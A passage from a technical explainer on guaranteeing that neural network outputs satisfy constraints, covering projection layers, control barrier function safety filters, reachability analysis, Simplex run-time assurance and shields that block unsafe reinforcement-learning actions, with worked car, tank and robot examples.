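The set of acceptable outputs may be a ball or another convex set (one that contains the whole straight line between any two of its points) rather than a region defined by limits on weighted sums. Usually, no formula gives the nearest point in such a set.

Πnet finds the acceptable point nearest to the raw output iteratively. It describes the acceptable set as the overlap of two simpler sets, typically the solutions to some linear equations and a box of upper and lower limits, with extra variables to connect them. Projecting onto either set is easy. The layer alternates between the two projections, much like the alternating corrections above, but each round also pulls the point towards the raw output, so that the process converges to the nearest acceptable point and not just any acceptable point. Training doesn't require storing every round. Another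 round would leave the final point unchanged, and the layer can use this condition to estimate how the point would shift if the raw output shifted.

In practice the layer stops after a fixed number of rounds. Grontas and colleagues show that the equations then hold exactly but the inequalities hold only approximately. They count a solution as acceptable if no constraint is broken by more than 0.001. That is fine for many planning problems, but it is weaker than HardNet's guarantee that the constraints are never broken. An engineer can tighten the limits slightly to allow for the error, if the acceptable set is large enough.

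*ENFORCE* (Lastrucci and Schweidtmann, 2025) handles nonlinear constraints, such as the equations of a chemical process. It replaces the constraint with a linear approximation at the current output, projects the output onto that approximation, and repeats until the remaining error is below a chosen tolerance. Suppose the outputs must satisfy y₁² + y₂² = 1. Starting from (1, 1), the first correction gives (0.75, 0.75), the second about (0.7083, 0.7083) and the third about (0.7071, 0.7071), which is correct to four decimal places.

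If the constraints are linear in the outputs, one step satisfies them exactly. Otherwise, the guarantee holds only if the raw output is already close enough to the acceptable set. At the raw output (0, 0), for example, the circle's equation gives no direction in which to move, so the method fails.

### Mixing in a safe answer

Constante Flores, Chen and Li (2025), in *Enforcing Hard Linear Constraints in Deep Learning Models with Decision Rules*, use two networks. A "task network" aims for the best answer, and a "safe network" gives an answer that satisfies every constraint but may be poor. The system returns

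y = (1 − α)·(task answer) + α·(safe answer),

with the smallest α from 0 to 1 that satisfies all the constraints. If the task answer is (1, 1) and the safe answer is (0, 0.9), the sum must fall from 2 to 1 and the safe answer would bring it down to 0.9. So α is 1/1.1, or about 0.91, and the result is roughly (0.09, 0.91).

The safe network is a "decision rule", a term from the theory of planning under uncertainty, and here it is a linear function of the input. Before the system goes into use, an optimiser finds the function that satisfies the constraints for every input in a declared region with the largest possible margin. Computing the function's output at run time then takes only a few multiplications. The guarantee holds only inside the declared region, so the system also needs an input check like those in the previous section. There may also be no linear function that satisfies the constraints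 across the whole region, even if each input on its own has an acceptable output.

### When the gradient vanishes

Projection can make training harder. With the constraint y₁ + y₂ ≤ 1, the raw outputs (1, 1), (2, 2) and (5, 5) all become (0.5, 0.5). Suppose the right answer for some example is (0, 0) and the network currently produces (5, 5). Training relies on the gradient, which measures how the loss changes as the raw output moves slightly. Here the gradient is zero, so training on this example doesn't correct the network, even though its answer is wrong.

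Schneider and Kuhn (2026), in *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning*, avoid this by sending every raw output to a different point. They choose an anchor u₀ well inside the acceptable set and draw a ray from it through the raw output u. Let q be u itself if u is acceptable, and otherwise the point where the ray leaves the set. The layer returns

u₀ + r·(q − u₀),

where r is always less than 1 and grows towards 1 as u moves away from the anchor. With the anchor at (0, 0) and one of their suggested formulas for r, the raw outputs (1, 1) and (5, 5) become about (0.35, 0.35) and (0.49, 0.49). Moving (5, 5) towards the anchor now lowers the loss, though only slightly, because the gradient still shrinks with distance.

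This has two drawbacks. The layer's outputs never quite reach the boundary, where the best answer often lies. The layer also changes outputs that were already acceptable. With the same settings, (0.25, 0.25) becomes (0.05, 0.05), so engineers can't simply attach the layer to a network trained without it.

The evidence that vanishing gradients matter in practice is mixed. Schneider and Kuhn trained networks to distribute taxis across 150 zones of a city, with a limit for each zone. Ordinary projection met 72 percent of demand and soft-radial projection met 84 percent. But RAYEN, an older method that also sends many raw outputs to the same boundary point, met 84 percent too. In a test on investment portfolios, soft-radial projection had an average Sharpe ratio (return relative to its variability) of 0.70, compared with 0.60 for RAYEN and 0.44 for ordinary projection. This result is encouraging,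 but it comes from only five training runs with one set of 11 assets.

### Guarantees, requirements and cost

All the hard methods below assume that an acceptable output exists for the input at hand.

| Method | Guarantee | Further requirements | Work at run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | None | A penalty weight | None |
| HardNet | Exact for linear constraints | Full row rank | One formula |
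| CAffNet | Exact for linear constraints | Enough memory for the candidates | Up to 2ᵐ − 1 candidates |
| Πnet | Equations exact, inequalities approximate | A convex set | Repeated projections |
| Decision rules | Exact for linear constraints | A declared input region and a safe rule | Two networks and a mixing step |
| Soft-radial | Exact for convex sets | A point inside the set | One formula, or a search along a ray |
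| ENFORCE | Within a tolerance, if the raw output is close | Smooth, independent constraints | Repeated projections |

"Exact" here ignores rounding errors, which can still push a result just past a limit.

In one common test, a network predicts the solutions of optimisation problems so that a user doesn't have to run a slow solver each time. Min and Azizan used artificial problems with 100 variables, 50 equations and 50 inequalities, the most constraints the rank condition allows. They compared several networks with IPOPT, a standard solver. DC3 is an older method that reduces violations with a fixed number of small correction steps.

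| Method | Average objective (lower is better) | Constraints broken, of 100 | Time for the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPOPT | −14.28 | 0 | 1,182 ms |
| Plain network | −27.43 | 62 | 0.3 ms |
| Penalty | −13.13 | 50 | 0.4 ms |
| DC3 | −12.57 | 0 | 9.6 ms |
| HardNet | −14.10 | 0 | 6.7 ms |

The plain network has the best objective value only because it doesn't have to satisfy the constraints. HardNet's objective value came within about 1.3 percent of the solver's, and HardNet was over 170 times faster. The penalty eliminated the inequality violations but left all 50 equations slightly violated.

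Zhao and colleagues ran a smaller version with five outputs and 11 inequality constraints, counting each equation as two. CAffNet violated none of these constraints on 1,000 test problems and came within 2 percent of IPOPT's average objective. HardNet violated nearly all the equations, by about 0.008 on average, but this is weak evidence against it because the problem doesn't meet its rank condition. CAffNet's 1,023 candidates per problem made it much slower than HardNet. It took 1.3 seconds on the test set, compared with less than 2 milliseconds for HardNet and 26 seconds for IPOPT.

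Neural networks have a clearer advantage on larger problems. Πnet typically solved a problem with 1,000 variables in 6 milliseconds, while IPOPT took about 10 seconds. For 1,024 problems at once, Πnet took 0.28 seconds and IPOPT took almost three hours. But these problems are non-convex, which makes them hard for a solver. On convex problems with 100 variables, a specialised solver took only 2 milliseconds for a single problem, compared with 5.5 for Πnet.

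The results for decision rules also show that a network isn't always better than a conventional solver. Constante Flores and colleagues tested their method on one portfolio problem and five power grids. It never broke a constraint, and its average loss of optimality was between 0 and 2.4 percent. But the commercial solver Gurobi, which finds the exact optimum, was faster on four of the six problems. The network was faster only on the two largest grids, where it took about 2.5 milliseconds and Gurobi took 4.4 and 5.5. For problems of this size, the solver is probably the better choice.

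Training with the layer in place also seems to matter. Zhao and colleagues trained a network to steer a simulated robot around obstacles, using limits on each command that keep the robot safe over time (explained in the next section). When they trained with CAffNet in place, the robot got close to its goal without a collision. When they added the layer only after training, it got stuck near an obstacle.

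### Where the guarantee ends

Sometimes no acceptable output exists. If customers need more electricity than the power stations can supply, no plan can both meet demand and stay within the stations' limits. CAffNet would then reject all its candidates and return nothing, and Πnet would still violate a constraint after its last round. The experiments hardly test this, because the researchers generated the artificial problems so that each had a solution. A deployed system has to detect when no solution exists and switch to a fallback, such as cutting off some customers in a planned order.

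A layer also calculates its limits from the input, which may be wrong. If a sensor reports an obstacle at 10 metres when it is 5 metres away, the layer sets too loose a limit, and the car may hit the obstacle while satisfying every computed constraint. Zhao and colleagues similarly note that their guarantees cover only the specified constraints and don't ensure that the list is complete or that the model of the system is accurate.

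An output can satisfy every constraint and still be wrong. Suppose a network recommends drug doses and a layer limits them to 10 milligrams. If the right dose is 2 milligrams and the network produces 50, the patient gets 10. That is much better than 50 but still five times the right dose, and anyone who sees only the final number will not notice the network's error. It therefore makes sense to record the raw output too and to treat a large correction as a reason to reject the answer. This check would not catch a wrong dose below the limit, such as 9 milligrams, because the layer would leave it unchanged.

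## Keeping a controlled system inside a safe region

An output layer can limit each command a network gives, but a machine's position and speed depend on all the commands it has received so far. A series of permitted commands can therefore lead to a state where no permitted command can prevent an accident. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug-delivery system, points out that tools which verify a network in isolation cannot show that the network and the machine together stay safe over time.

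Training doesn't fill this gap. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) lists the guarantees of each family of learning methods. For model-free reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error without a model of the machine, it lists "none intrinsic", so engineers usually have to add the guarantee from outside.

### A car and a wall

Suppose a car is d metres from a wall and travels towards it at v metres per second. Its brakes can reduce its speed by at most 5 m/s every second, so it needs v²/10 metres to stop. The distance it would have left over is

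h = d − v²/10.

At 20 m/s, the car needs 40 metres to stop. If the wall is 50 metres away, h is 10 and the car can stop with 10 metres to spare. If the wall is 30 metres away, h is −10. The car hasn't hit anything yet, but even with full braking it will reach the wall at 10 m/s.

A rule that forbids only the collision itself takes effect too late. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes states that break no rule now from states in which the system can keep obeying the rules.

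The states in which the system can go on obeying the rules have to form an invariant set, a region that it never has to leave. To check that the region h ≥ 0 qualifies, let b be the braking. The distance falls at the rate v and the speed at the rate b, so

dh/dt = −v + v·b/5 = −v·(1 − b/5).

With full braking (b = 5) this is zero, and h stays constant until the car stops. Every state in the region therefore has a permitted command that keeps the car inside the region. No larger region would work, because every state outside this one leads to a crash.

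Engineers call such a region control invariant, meaning that some controller can keep the system inside. It is forward invariant under a particular controller if that controller keeps the system inside. The region h ≥ 0 is control invariant, but it is not forward invariant under a controller that never brakes, because that controller will drive out of it.

### The barrier condition

One way to protect the car is to wait until h reaches 0 and then brake fully. A control barrier function allows a gentler approach. It is a function h that is positive inside the safe region and zero on its boundary, together with a limit on how fast h may fall:

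dh/dt ≥ −α·h,

where α is a positive number that the engineer chooses. Far from the boundary, h may fall quickly. As it gets smaller it must fall more slowly, and at h = 0 it may not fall at all. For the car, the condition becomes

b ≥ 5·(1 − α·h/v).

With α = 1 and a speed of 20 m/s, this gives the following limits:

| Distance to the wall | h | Least braking allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 80 m | 40 | −5 m/s² (the car may even accelerate) |
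| 60 m | 20 | 0 |
| 50 m | 10 | 2.5 m/s² |
| 40 m | 0 | 5 m/s² |

The value of α determines how early the braking starts. At 50 metres, α = 0.5 requires braking at 3.75 m/s², while α = 2 requires no braking yet. In each case h shrinks no faster than an exponential decay, so it can approach zero but not cross it.

### Changing the command as little as possible

A safety filter sits between the controller and the machine and applies this condition to every command. For a system whose state x changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)·u when the command is u, the filter solves

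minimise ‖u − u_c‖² subject to ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)·u) ≥ −α·h(x),

with u also inside the limits of the motors or brakes. Here u_c is the controller's own command, and ∇h(x) lists how much h changes with each state variable. The left side of the condition is therefore dh/dt. Manda, Chen and Fazlyab (2024), in *Learning Performance-oriented Control Barrier Functions Under Complex Safety Constraints and Limited Actuation*, use this form, with a slightly more general function in place of α·h.

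The problem is a quadratic program, which minimises a sum of squares under linear conditions. The conditions are linear in u because x is already known, so the solution is a projection like those in the previous section, except that the limits change with the state. Zhao and colleagues' simulated robot had limits of this kind. For the car, the filter passes on the larger of the controller's braking and the least braking allowed. At 50 metres, it raises a command to brake at 1 m/s² to 2.5 m/s² and leaves a command to brake at 4 m/s² unchanged.

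The filter doesn't depend on how the controller arrived at its command. Hobbs and colleagues note that a more complex controller doesn't make the filter harder to verify, and that engineers don't have to verify the filter again when the controller changes. This is a large practical advantage over a proof about the network, which retraining invalidates. They add that a filter is meant to increase confidence in a system, but that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller.

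Solving even a small optimization problem hundreds of times a second can cause trouble. In *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation*, Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues (2025) explain that an aircraft maker would have to certify the solver for every flight situation, and that the solver might not finish in time. Reinforcement learning has a similar difficulty, because training runs many simulations in parallel and each would need a solution at every step. The paper shows that a formula gives the solution directly when it is known which conditions are exactly at their limits. The filter keeps using the same formula until a few simple tests show that a different set of conditions is at its limits, and only then calls the solver.

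### Reachability analysis

The filter needs a valid h, and most machines are too complicated for a formula like the car's. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis computes one. Let ℓ(x) be the immediate margin, which for the car is the distance d. The method looks for

V(x) = the smallest margin at any future time, if the system uses the best possible commands from x onwards.

The usual calculation covers the state space with a grid and works roughly as follows:

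1. Set V to ℓ at every grid point.
2. At each point, find the command that leads to the next state with the highest V.
3. Replace V at the point by that value or by ℓ, whichever is smaller.
4. Repeat until the values stop changing.

For the car, the best command is always full braking, and the smallest distance along the way is d − v²/10, so the calculation reproduces h. In general, the states where V is at least 0 form the largest possible safe region, apart from errors due to the grid.

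The grid is also the main weakness. With 100 values per variable, two variables need 10,000 points and six need a trillion. Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025), in *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, say the method is typically limited to systems with fewer than six state variables. A realistic aircraft model has more variables than this limit allows.

### Filters that keep a backup plan

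A predictive filter checks the controller's command at each step rather than computing the whole safe region in advance. It allows the command if it could be the first move of a plan that obeys every limit and ends in a state known to be safe, such as stopped in front of the wall. It then stores that plan.

Suppose the car is 50 metres away at 20 m/s, its controller commands it to coast, and the filter acts every 0.2 seconds. Coasting for one step brings the car to 46 metres, and a second step brings it to 42 metres. The car can still stop from either distance, so the filter allows both steps. A third would bring it to 38 metres, where no plan could prevent a crash, so the filter rejects the command. It can then use the plan from the previous step, which was to brake fully from 42 metres and would stop the car 2 metres short. It can also look for a smaller change to the command. Braking at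 about 2.5 m/s² for this one step leaves just enough room for full braking afterwards.

Wabersich and colleagues rate predictive filters as scalable for linear systems, where the next state is a weighted sum of the current state and command. But the filter has to solve a planning problem at every step, and engineers can only indirectly control how early it intervenes, for example by changing the length of the plan.

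### Switching to a trusted controller

The Simplex design uses two complete controllers: a main one, which may be a neural network that nobody can fully analyse, and a backup that is simple enough to analyse but may perform the task badly. A monitor checks whether the backup could still keep the system safe starting from the next state. If not, the backup takes over at once.

If the car's backup brakes steadily at 3 m/s², the car needs v²/6 metres to stop, or about 67 metres at 20 m/s. The monitor must switch at that distance, even though harder braking could still stop the car in time at 40 metres, so a cautious backup makes the usable region smaller. But the engineers don't need a formula for that region, because the monitor can simulate the backup from the current state and check whether it breaks a rule.

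Hobbs and colleagues use the broader term run-time assurance for all systems that check and correct commands in this way. Their main example is a collision-avoidance system on the F-16 fighter, where the pilot is the main controller. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The automatic system levelled the wings and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. This rescue shows that the mechanism can work in a real emergency when the controller has stopped responding, but one case can't establish how often such a system fails.

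### How the methods compare

The table shows when each method would first make the car brake if its controller wanted to coast at 20 m/s.

| Method | First braking | With more state variables | Work at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier function, α = 1 | At 60 m, gently | A valid h becomes hard to find | A small quadratic program |
| Reachability | At 40 m, fully | The grid grows exponentially | Looking up a value |
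| Predictive filter, 0.2 s steps | Between 44 and 40 m | Scales well for linear systems | A planning problem |
| Simplex, backup braking at 3 m/s² | At 67 m, by the backup | Depends on the backup | Simulating the backup |

Reachability intervenes later than the barrier function, which leaves the controller more freedom but makes the correction more abrupt. Passengers would probably prefer the barrier function for its smoother corrections, while a racing driver would prefer reachability for the extra freedom.

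Wabersich and colleagues, who work at Bosch, combine two of these approaches for linear systems with convex limits. Engineers already have efficient ways to compute an invariant set for such systems, even with many variables. The Bosch method converts the set into a barrier function. It finds the smallest factor γ by which one would have to scale the set so that it just contains the current state, and defines h = 1 − γ. If the set runs from −10 to 10 and the state is 8, then γ is 0.8 and h is 0.2. The filter then requires

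h(next state) ≥ (1 − s)·h(current state),

with s between 0 and 1. With s = 0.5, the next h must be at least 0.1, so the state may move to 9 at most. With s = 1 it may go all the way to 10. If a disturbance pushes the state out of the set, the filter can also steer it back, provided that it is still inside a somewhat larger set computed for this purpose.

The method was tested on an electric motor drive that needs a new command every 150 millionths of a second. The filter's slowest calculation took 28.04 millionths, less than a fifth of that time, so computing time is a weak objection to filters for small linear systems. For more complicated safe sets, the paper also proposes a learned approximation that runs faster, but the formal guarantee applies only to the exact calculation.

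### Barrier functions that are neural networks

For nonlinear systems with too many variables for a grid, researchers can train a neural network to compute h. The network may be wrong, and then the filter will keep the system inside a region that isn't safe. The verification methods described earlier can help find such errors, because a barrier network is usually small.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, prove two properties. If the network outputs a positive h inside the region (they use the opposite sign), the properties are:

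- every state with h ≥ 0 obeys the safety rule;
- from every state with h ≥ 0, the backup controller's command leads to another state with h ≥ 0.

To check the second property, they join the barrier network, the controller and a model of the machine into one large network. It takes the current state as input, and its outputs include h now and h one step later. A counterexample is a state where h is at least 0 now and negative one step later. All the parts are piecewise linear, so the mixed-integer encoding can represent them exactly. Unlike a local robustness property, each of these properties has to hold over the entire state space.

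Training starts from an approximate solution of the reachability problem. A fast search then looks for counterexamples in large batches, and training adjusts the network to remove them. When the search finds almost no more, the verifier runs and either proves both properties or returns another counterexample for training.

This process tends to shrink the safe region, since the easiest way to remove a counterexample is to declare more states unsafe. In some experiments the region disappeared. Yang and colleagues counter this by adding states that satisfy the rule and enter the region within one step. An invariant region remains invariant after such an addition.

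They succeeded on all nine tasks in their benchmark, called Cersyve-9, using barrier networks with two hidden layers of 32 neurons. Five of the results are:

| Task | State variables | Time for the final proof | Share of safe states kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 3.9 s | 96% |
| Cart with a pole | 4 | 171.5 s | 40% |
| Moving point and obstacle | 4 | 48.2 s | 59% |
| Robot dog | 5 | 311.9 s | 87% |
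| Robot arm | 6 | 5.5 s | 40% |

The last column gives an estimate of how many of the states that are safe under the backup controller lie inside the proved region. For the cart and the arm, a filter would block the system from entering more than half of these states. The robot arm has the most variables but one of the faster proofs, probably because its dynamics are linear. The proof times also depend on a training method that reduces the number of straight pieces. Without it, verifying some tasks took longer than the two-hour limit.

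The best argument for verification comes from a real robot dog, on which an earlier team had used an unverified network as a safety filter. Yang and colleagues found a starting state that this network labelled safe but from which the robot broke the distance limit. Their own network labelled the same state unsafe.

General verifiers now handle these problems well. Ladner and colleagues included 12 of them in the 2026 competition, and three tools solved them all, finding six proofs and six counterexamples. The benchmark supplies each task's network before and after the final training, which presumably explains the even split. Three other tools, SuperSimple, SobolBox and n2v, found all six counterexamples but no proofs.

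Results conflicted on another control benchmark, which had 50 properties about adaptive cruise control. α,β-CROWN proved 34 properties and refuted 16, but Vibecheck and PyRAT each returned 17 counterexamples, and the organisers penalised none of the tools. At least one property therefore counted as both proved and refuted, probably because the competition allows a small error in counterexamples. An error that small hardly matters for a car, but an engineer who relies on a proof should still leave some margin.

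Manda and colleagues make the first property true by construction. They write h as a known safety margin minus a network output that can't be negative, so h can't be positive where the margin is negative. They tried this on a model of an F-16 with seven state variables. Training makes the network satisfy the invariance condition only approximately, so a filter based on it still needs a separate proof. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) uses the straight-line bounds described earlier for this kind of proof.

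Another option is to verify the controller itself, so that it needs no filter to correct it while it runs. *Vancomycert* describes VerSAILLE, a method that starts from a rule about safe commands that engineers have proved with a theorem prover for physical systems. The method converts the rule into a property of the network, and any network with that property is guaranteed to keep the system safe for unlimited time. For the car, the property would be braking of at least 5·(1 − h/v) at every distance and speed in the region.

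### Wrong models and wrong measurements

All these guarantees depend on a model of the machine. Suppose the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 m/s², so it needs 50 metres to stop from 20 m/s. If it is 50 metres from the wall, it must brake fully at once. A barrier filter designed for a dry road commands only 2.5 m/s² at that distance and increases the braking as h falls. By the time it commands more than the brakes can deliver, the car is moving too fast to stop, and it hits the wall at about 5 m/s. A delay is similarly harmful. If the brakes take half a second to respond on a dry road, the car travels 10 metres in that time, which is its whole margin.

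Hobbs and colleagues say that guarantees derived from a model are invalid when the real system deviates from it significantly. The usual remedy is to allow for a range of behaviour. An engineer who expects braking of at least 4 m/s² can use h = d − v²/8, which is safe on both wet and dry roads but keeps the car further from the wall than necessary when the road is dry. The Cersyve proofs also depend on a model. For tasks with nonlinear dynamics, Yang and colleagues replaced the equations of motion with networks fitted to data, so the proofs apply to the fitted networks and not to the original equations, let alone a real robot.

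Sensor errors also reduce the margin. If the car's distance reading may be wrong by up to 2 metres and its speed reading by up to 1 m/s, the filter has to use the worst combination. With readings of 50 metres and 20 m/s, it must use 48 metres and 21 m/s, and h falls from 10 to 3.9. The required braking at α = 1 rises from 2.5 to about 4.1 m/s². This calculation requires knowing how large the errors can be, which is difficult when another neural network estimates the distance from camera images.

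### When no command satisfies the filter

A function can look like a sensible barrier and still require more than the machine can do. Suppose an engineer ignores the limit on braking and uses h = d − v, which keeps the car at least one second from the wall at its current speed. With α = 1, the barrier condition becomes b ≥ 2v − d. At 20 m/s, this requires no braking until the wall is 40 metres away, when only immediate full braking could prevent a crash. The condition requires less than that at first, so the crash becomes unavoidable. As the car gets closer, the condition requires more than the maximum 5 m/s², and the quadratic program has no solution.

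Manda and colleagues stress that a solution is guaranteed throughout operation only if the barrier function accounts for the actuator limits. Several barriers can also conflict. A wall ahead might require braking of at least 3 m/s² while a truck close behind allows at most 2 m/s². The system can meet each condition alone, but an engineer has to check that it can always meet them together.

### Safe but stuck

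A filter can also stop a system from doing its job. Suppose a robot's goal lies behind a long wall, and its controller always heads straight for the goal. The filter removes the part of the command that points into the wall, so the robot slides along the wall until it is directly opposite the goal. There the whole command points into the wall, so the smallest change that makes the command safe is to reduce it to zero, and the robot stays there indefinitely without breaking any safety rule.

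Engineers call this a deadlock. It happens because the filter corrects one command at a time without planning a route round the wall. Zhao and colleagues' robot got stuck in a similar way when they added its safety layer only after training. A deadlock is mostly a nuisance for a warehouse robot, but an aircraft or a car on a motorway can't simply stop, so its designers have to treat a deadlock as a safety problem.

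### Minimum phase conditions

*When are safety filters safe?* (Choi, Tomlin and colleagues, 2025) describes a less obvious failure, in which a filter can satisfy its constraint forever while another part of the state grows without limit, even though the original controller would have kept the whole state bounded.

Suppose a filter stops a self-balancing scooter's wheels from rolling backwards past a line on the floor. If the scooter starts to tip backwards when its wheels are at the line, they have to roll back past it to get under the scooter's weight. The filter prevents this, so the wheels stay on the permitted side and the scooter falls over.

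A system with two variables shows the same thing in numbers. Let

dx/dt = z + u and dz/dt = −u,

where u is the command and the rule is that x must stay at or above 0. Suppose x = 0 and z = −1. To stop x from falling, the filter needs u to be at least 1. But this command makes z fall, so the filter needs a larger u to hold x at 0, which makes z fall faster. After five seconds, z has reached about −148. Larger commands don't help, because they push z down even more. Without the filter, a suitable controller could bring both variables back to 0 by letting x go below 0 for a while.

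Control engineers have long known a related problem, which arises when a controller holds one quantity constant. They call the system minimum phase if its remaining variables then settle down. A barrier filter is less strict, because it only keeps h from going negative and may let it rise. Choi and colleagues therefore ask whether the remaining variables can settle using pushes in only the one direction that the barrier condition allows. If they can, and some further conditions hold, the whole state stays bounded. In the two-variable example they can't, because every extra push drives a negative z further below zero.

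An engineer can look for this problem before using the filter by including limits on all the important variables, not just the one in the original rule. For example, if z must also stay between −5 and 5, the state x = 0 and z = −1 lies outside every invariant set, and a reachability calculation would classify it as unsafe. However, the engineer must then find an invariant set in more variables, which a simple barrier on x seemed to make unnecessary.

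## Blocking an agent's unsafe actions

The safety filters in the previous section correct commands that can take any value in a range, such as a braking force. Many agents instead choose from a short list of actions, such as opening or closing a valve, and a safety rule may concern the order of those actions as well as the current state. A shield is a component that enforces such rules by blocking or replacing an agent's unsafe actions. It is computed from a formal rule and a model of the environment.

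*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted shields to agents that learn by trial and error. In one example, an agent controls the inlet valve of a 100-litre hot-water tank, deciding every second whether the valve is open or closed. When the valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second, and up to 1 litre per second may flow out at any time. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and after every switch the valve must keep its new position for at least three seconds, to limit wear. The agent must learn to keep heating costs low within these rules.

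### Rules in temporal logic

Temporal logic extends ordinary logic with operators for time. In the version used here, G means "at every step", X means "at the next step" and F means "at some later step". The rule for the tank has four parts, all of which must hold:

- G(level > 0)
- G(level < 100)
- G((open and X close) → (XX close and XXX close))
- G((close and X open) → (XX open and XXX open))

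The third part means that if the valve is open now and closed a second later, it must also be closed two and three seconds from now. The sequence open, closed, closed, open breaks this rule. The fourth part applies the same rule to opening.

Alshiekh and colleagues' shields enforce safety specifications, which are rules whose violation always shows up after a finite number of steps. "The tank is full at some later step" is not a safety specification, because a tank that has not filled yet could still fill later, so no shield could detect a step at which the agent broke the rule.

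### A game against the environment

A shield has to act before a violation occurs. If the valve opens at 95 litres, the level is still safe, but the valve must then stay open for three seconds and the level could reach an unsafe 101 litres. To predict this, the shield needs a model of what the tank can do next. The model can be rough and leave out heating costs, but it must allow for everything the real tank might do.

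A program turns the rule and the model into a game between two players. Each second, the environment chooses the flows within their limits, and the agent chooses the valve position. The environment wins if the rule is ever broken. The winning region is the set of states from which the agent can avoid this forever, however the environment plays, so it does the same job as an invariant set. In whole litres, the program finds it roughly as follows:

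1. Remove every state that already breaks the rule, such as a level of 100.
2. Remove every state from which the environment can force the game into a removed state. For example, if the level is 98 and the valve must stay open for one more second, the level may reach 100.
3. Repeat. If the level is 96 and the valve must stay open for two more seconds, the level may be 98 a second later with one second still to go. The last round removed that state, so this one goes too.
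4. Stop when a round removes nothing.

The shield allows an action only if it leads to a state in the winning region whatever the environment does. At 94 litres, opening the valve could lead to 96 litres with two seconds left before the agent may close it again, so the shield blocks it. At 93 litres, the level can reach at most 99 in that time, so the shield allows it. Below 4 litres, the shield blocks closing the valve, because the tank could lose 3 litres before the valve may reopen. The full game has 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second.

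Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield enforces the rule and interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, according to the model, the agent might then be unable to prevent a violation. Both results depend on the model, as they do for a safety filter. In the game, any departure from the model counts as a win for the agent, so if a faulty pipe delivers 3 litres per second, which the model rules out, the shield may allow any action from then on.

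### Before or after the agent's choice

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. At 95 litres with the valve closed, the only action on the list is to keep it closed. A post-posed shield checks the action the agent has chosen and replaces it only if it is unsafe. This kind of shield also works with an agent that has finished training, and the agent needs no information about the shield.

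If a post-posed shield replaces an action during training, the developers have to decide what reward to assign to the rejected action. They can penalise it, so that the agent tends to avoid it, or give it whatever reward the replacement earned. With the second method, the agent may keep choosing "open" at 95 litres, which does no harm as long as the shield changes it to "stay closed". With either method, the trained agent may still choose unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on.

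The agent can also submit a ranked list of actions, from which the shield takes the first safe one. The agent then learns about every action it ranked higher, as well as the one carried out.

### Shields and the speed of learning

In most of Alshiekh and colleagues' experiments, agents learned faster with a shield, even though it stopped them from trying some actions. On the water tank, all the agents found the best policy, but the shielded ones found it much sooner. A simulated car learning to drive round a block learned faster with a shield and never hit a wall, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training.

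In a small grid world, a robot had to visit two areas while avoiding walls and a moving opponent. Only the agent that ranked three actions at a time, without penalties, found the shortest route. The video game Seaquest, where the agent steers a submarine, was the only experiment in which the shield made no difference to the score, but it prevented every violation of two rules about when to surface.

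The gain probably arises because a shielded agent wastes no training time on crashes and, with a ranked list, can update its estimates for up to four actions in one step. But these were small simulated problems, and for the grid worlds the researchers had an exact model of the environment. The shields took at most two seconds to compute. To shield an agent facing thousands of interacting quantities, someone would first have to write a much larger model.

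### Uncertain environments

In many environments, no action is perfectly safe. A delivery robot that shares a corridor with people always has some chance of a collision, so a shield that required guaranteed safety would have an empty winning region. Probabilistic shields use the probability of a violation instead.

*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf et al., 2022) describes a shield that calculates, for each available action, the lowest achievable probability of a violation within the next k steps. The number of steps must be limited because small risks add up. A risk of 0.1 percent per step grows to more than 99 percent over 5,000 steps, and over that many steps every action looks equally unsafe. With a short horizon, the shield can distinguish between actions but can't detect dead ends beyond the horizon.

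The shield then compares each action with the safest one. It allows an action if

δ × (risk of the action) ≤ (risk of the safest action),

where δ is a number from 0 to 1. Suppose three actions carry risks of 2, 3 and 10 percent. With δ = 0.5, the shield allows any risk up to 4 percent, so it blocks only the third. With δ = 1, it allows only the first.

The risk figures are optimistic because they are based on the agent taking the safest available action at every later decision, which the shield doesn't force it to do. Könighofer and colleagues mention the stricter alternative of assuming the most dangerous later behaviour, which would block more actions.

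Calculating the risk of every action in every situation in advance is often impossible. If each robot can be in 200 positions, three robots can be arranged in 8 million ways and four in 1.6 billion. An online shield calculates only the risks it needs, between the agent's decisions. For example, a robot entering a corridor has no decision to make until it reaches the far end. In that time, the shield calculates the risk of each turn the robot could take there, allowing for everything the other robots might do in the meantime. This calculation has no guaranteed time limit, so the method suits only agents that can safely wait for it to finish.

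### When no safe action remains

A shield based on a winning region always leaves the agent at least one safe action, provided that the agent starts inside the region and the model of the environment is correct.

An agent under a probabilistic shield can reach a state where every action is dangerous. The relative rule above always allows at least the safest action, so the agent can still act, but the rule can become too lenient when the danger is greatest. If the three actions have risks of 60, 70 and 90 percent and δ is 0.5, the shield allows all three. Könighofer and colleagues suggest temporarily raising δ to 1 in critical situations, which leaves only the 60 percent action. Another option is to set a fixed limit, say 5 percent, and permit only the safest action if none meets it. This is sensible, but the safest action still carries a 60 percent risk. Designers can reduce the danger only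 by making the shield look further ahead, so that the agent rarely gets into such a state.

The same researchers tested whether an agent can learn safe habits from a shield and later do without it. They trained agents to play a two-player version of the game Snake. Shielded agents did better during training in every case, but once the shield was off, most of them behaved less safely than agents trained without one. An agent that has never crashed has had little chance to learn what leads to a crash. Penalties for blocked actions did not fix the problem.

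### Rules for tool calls

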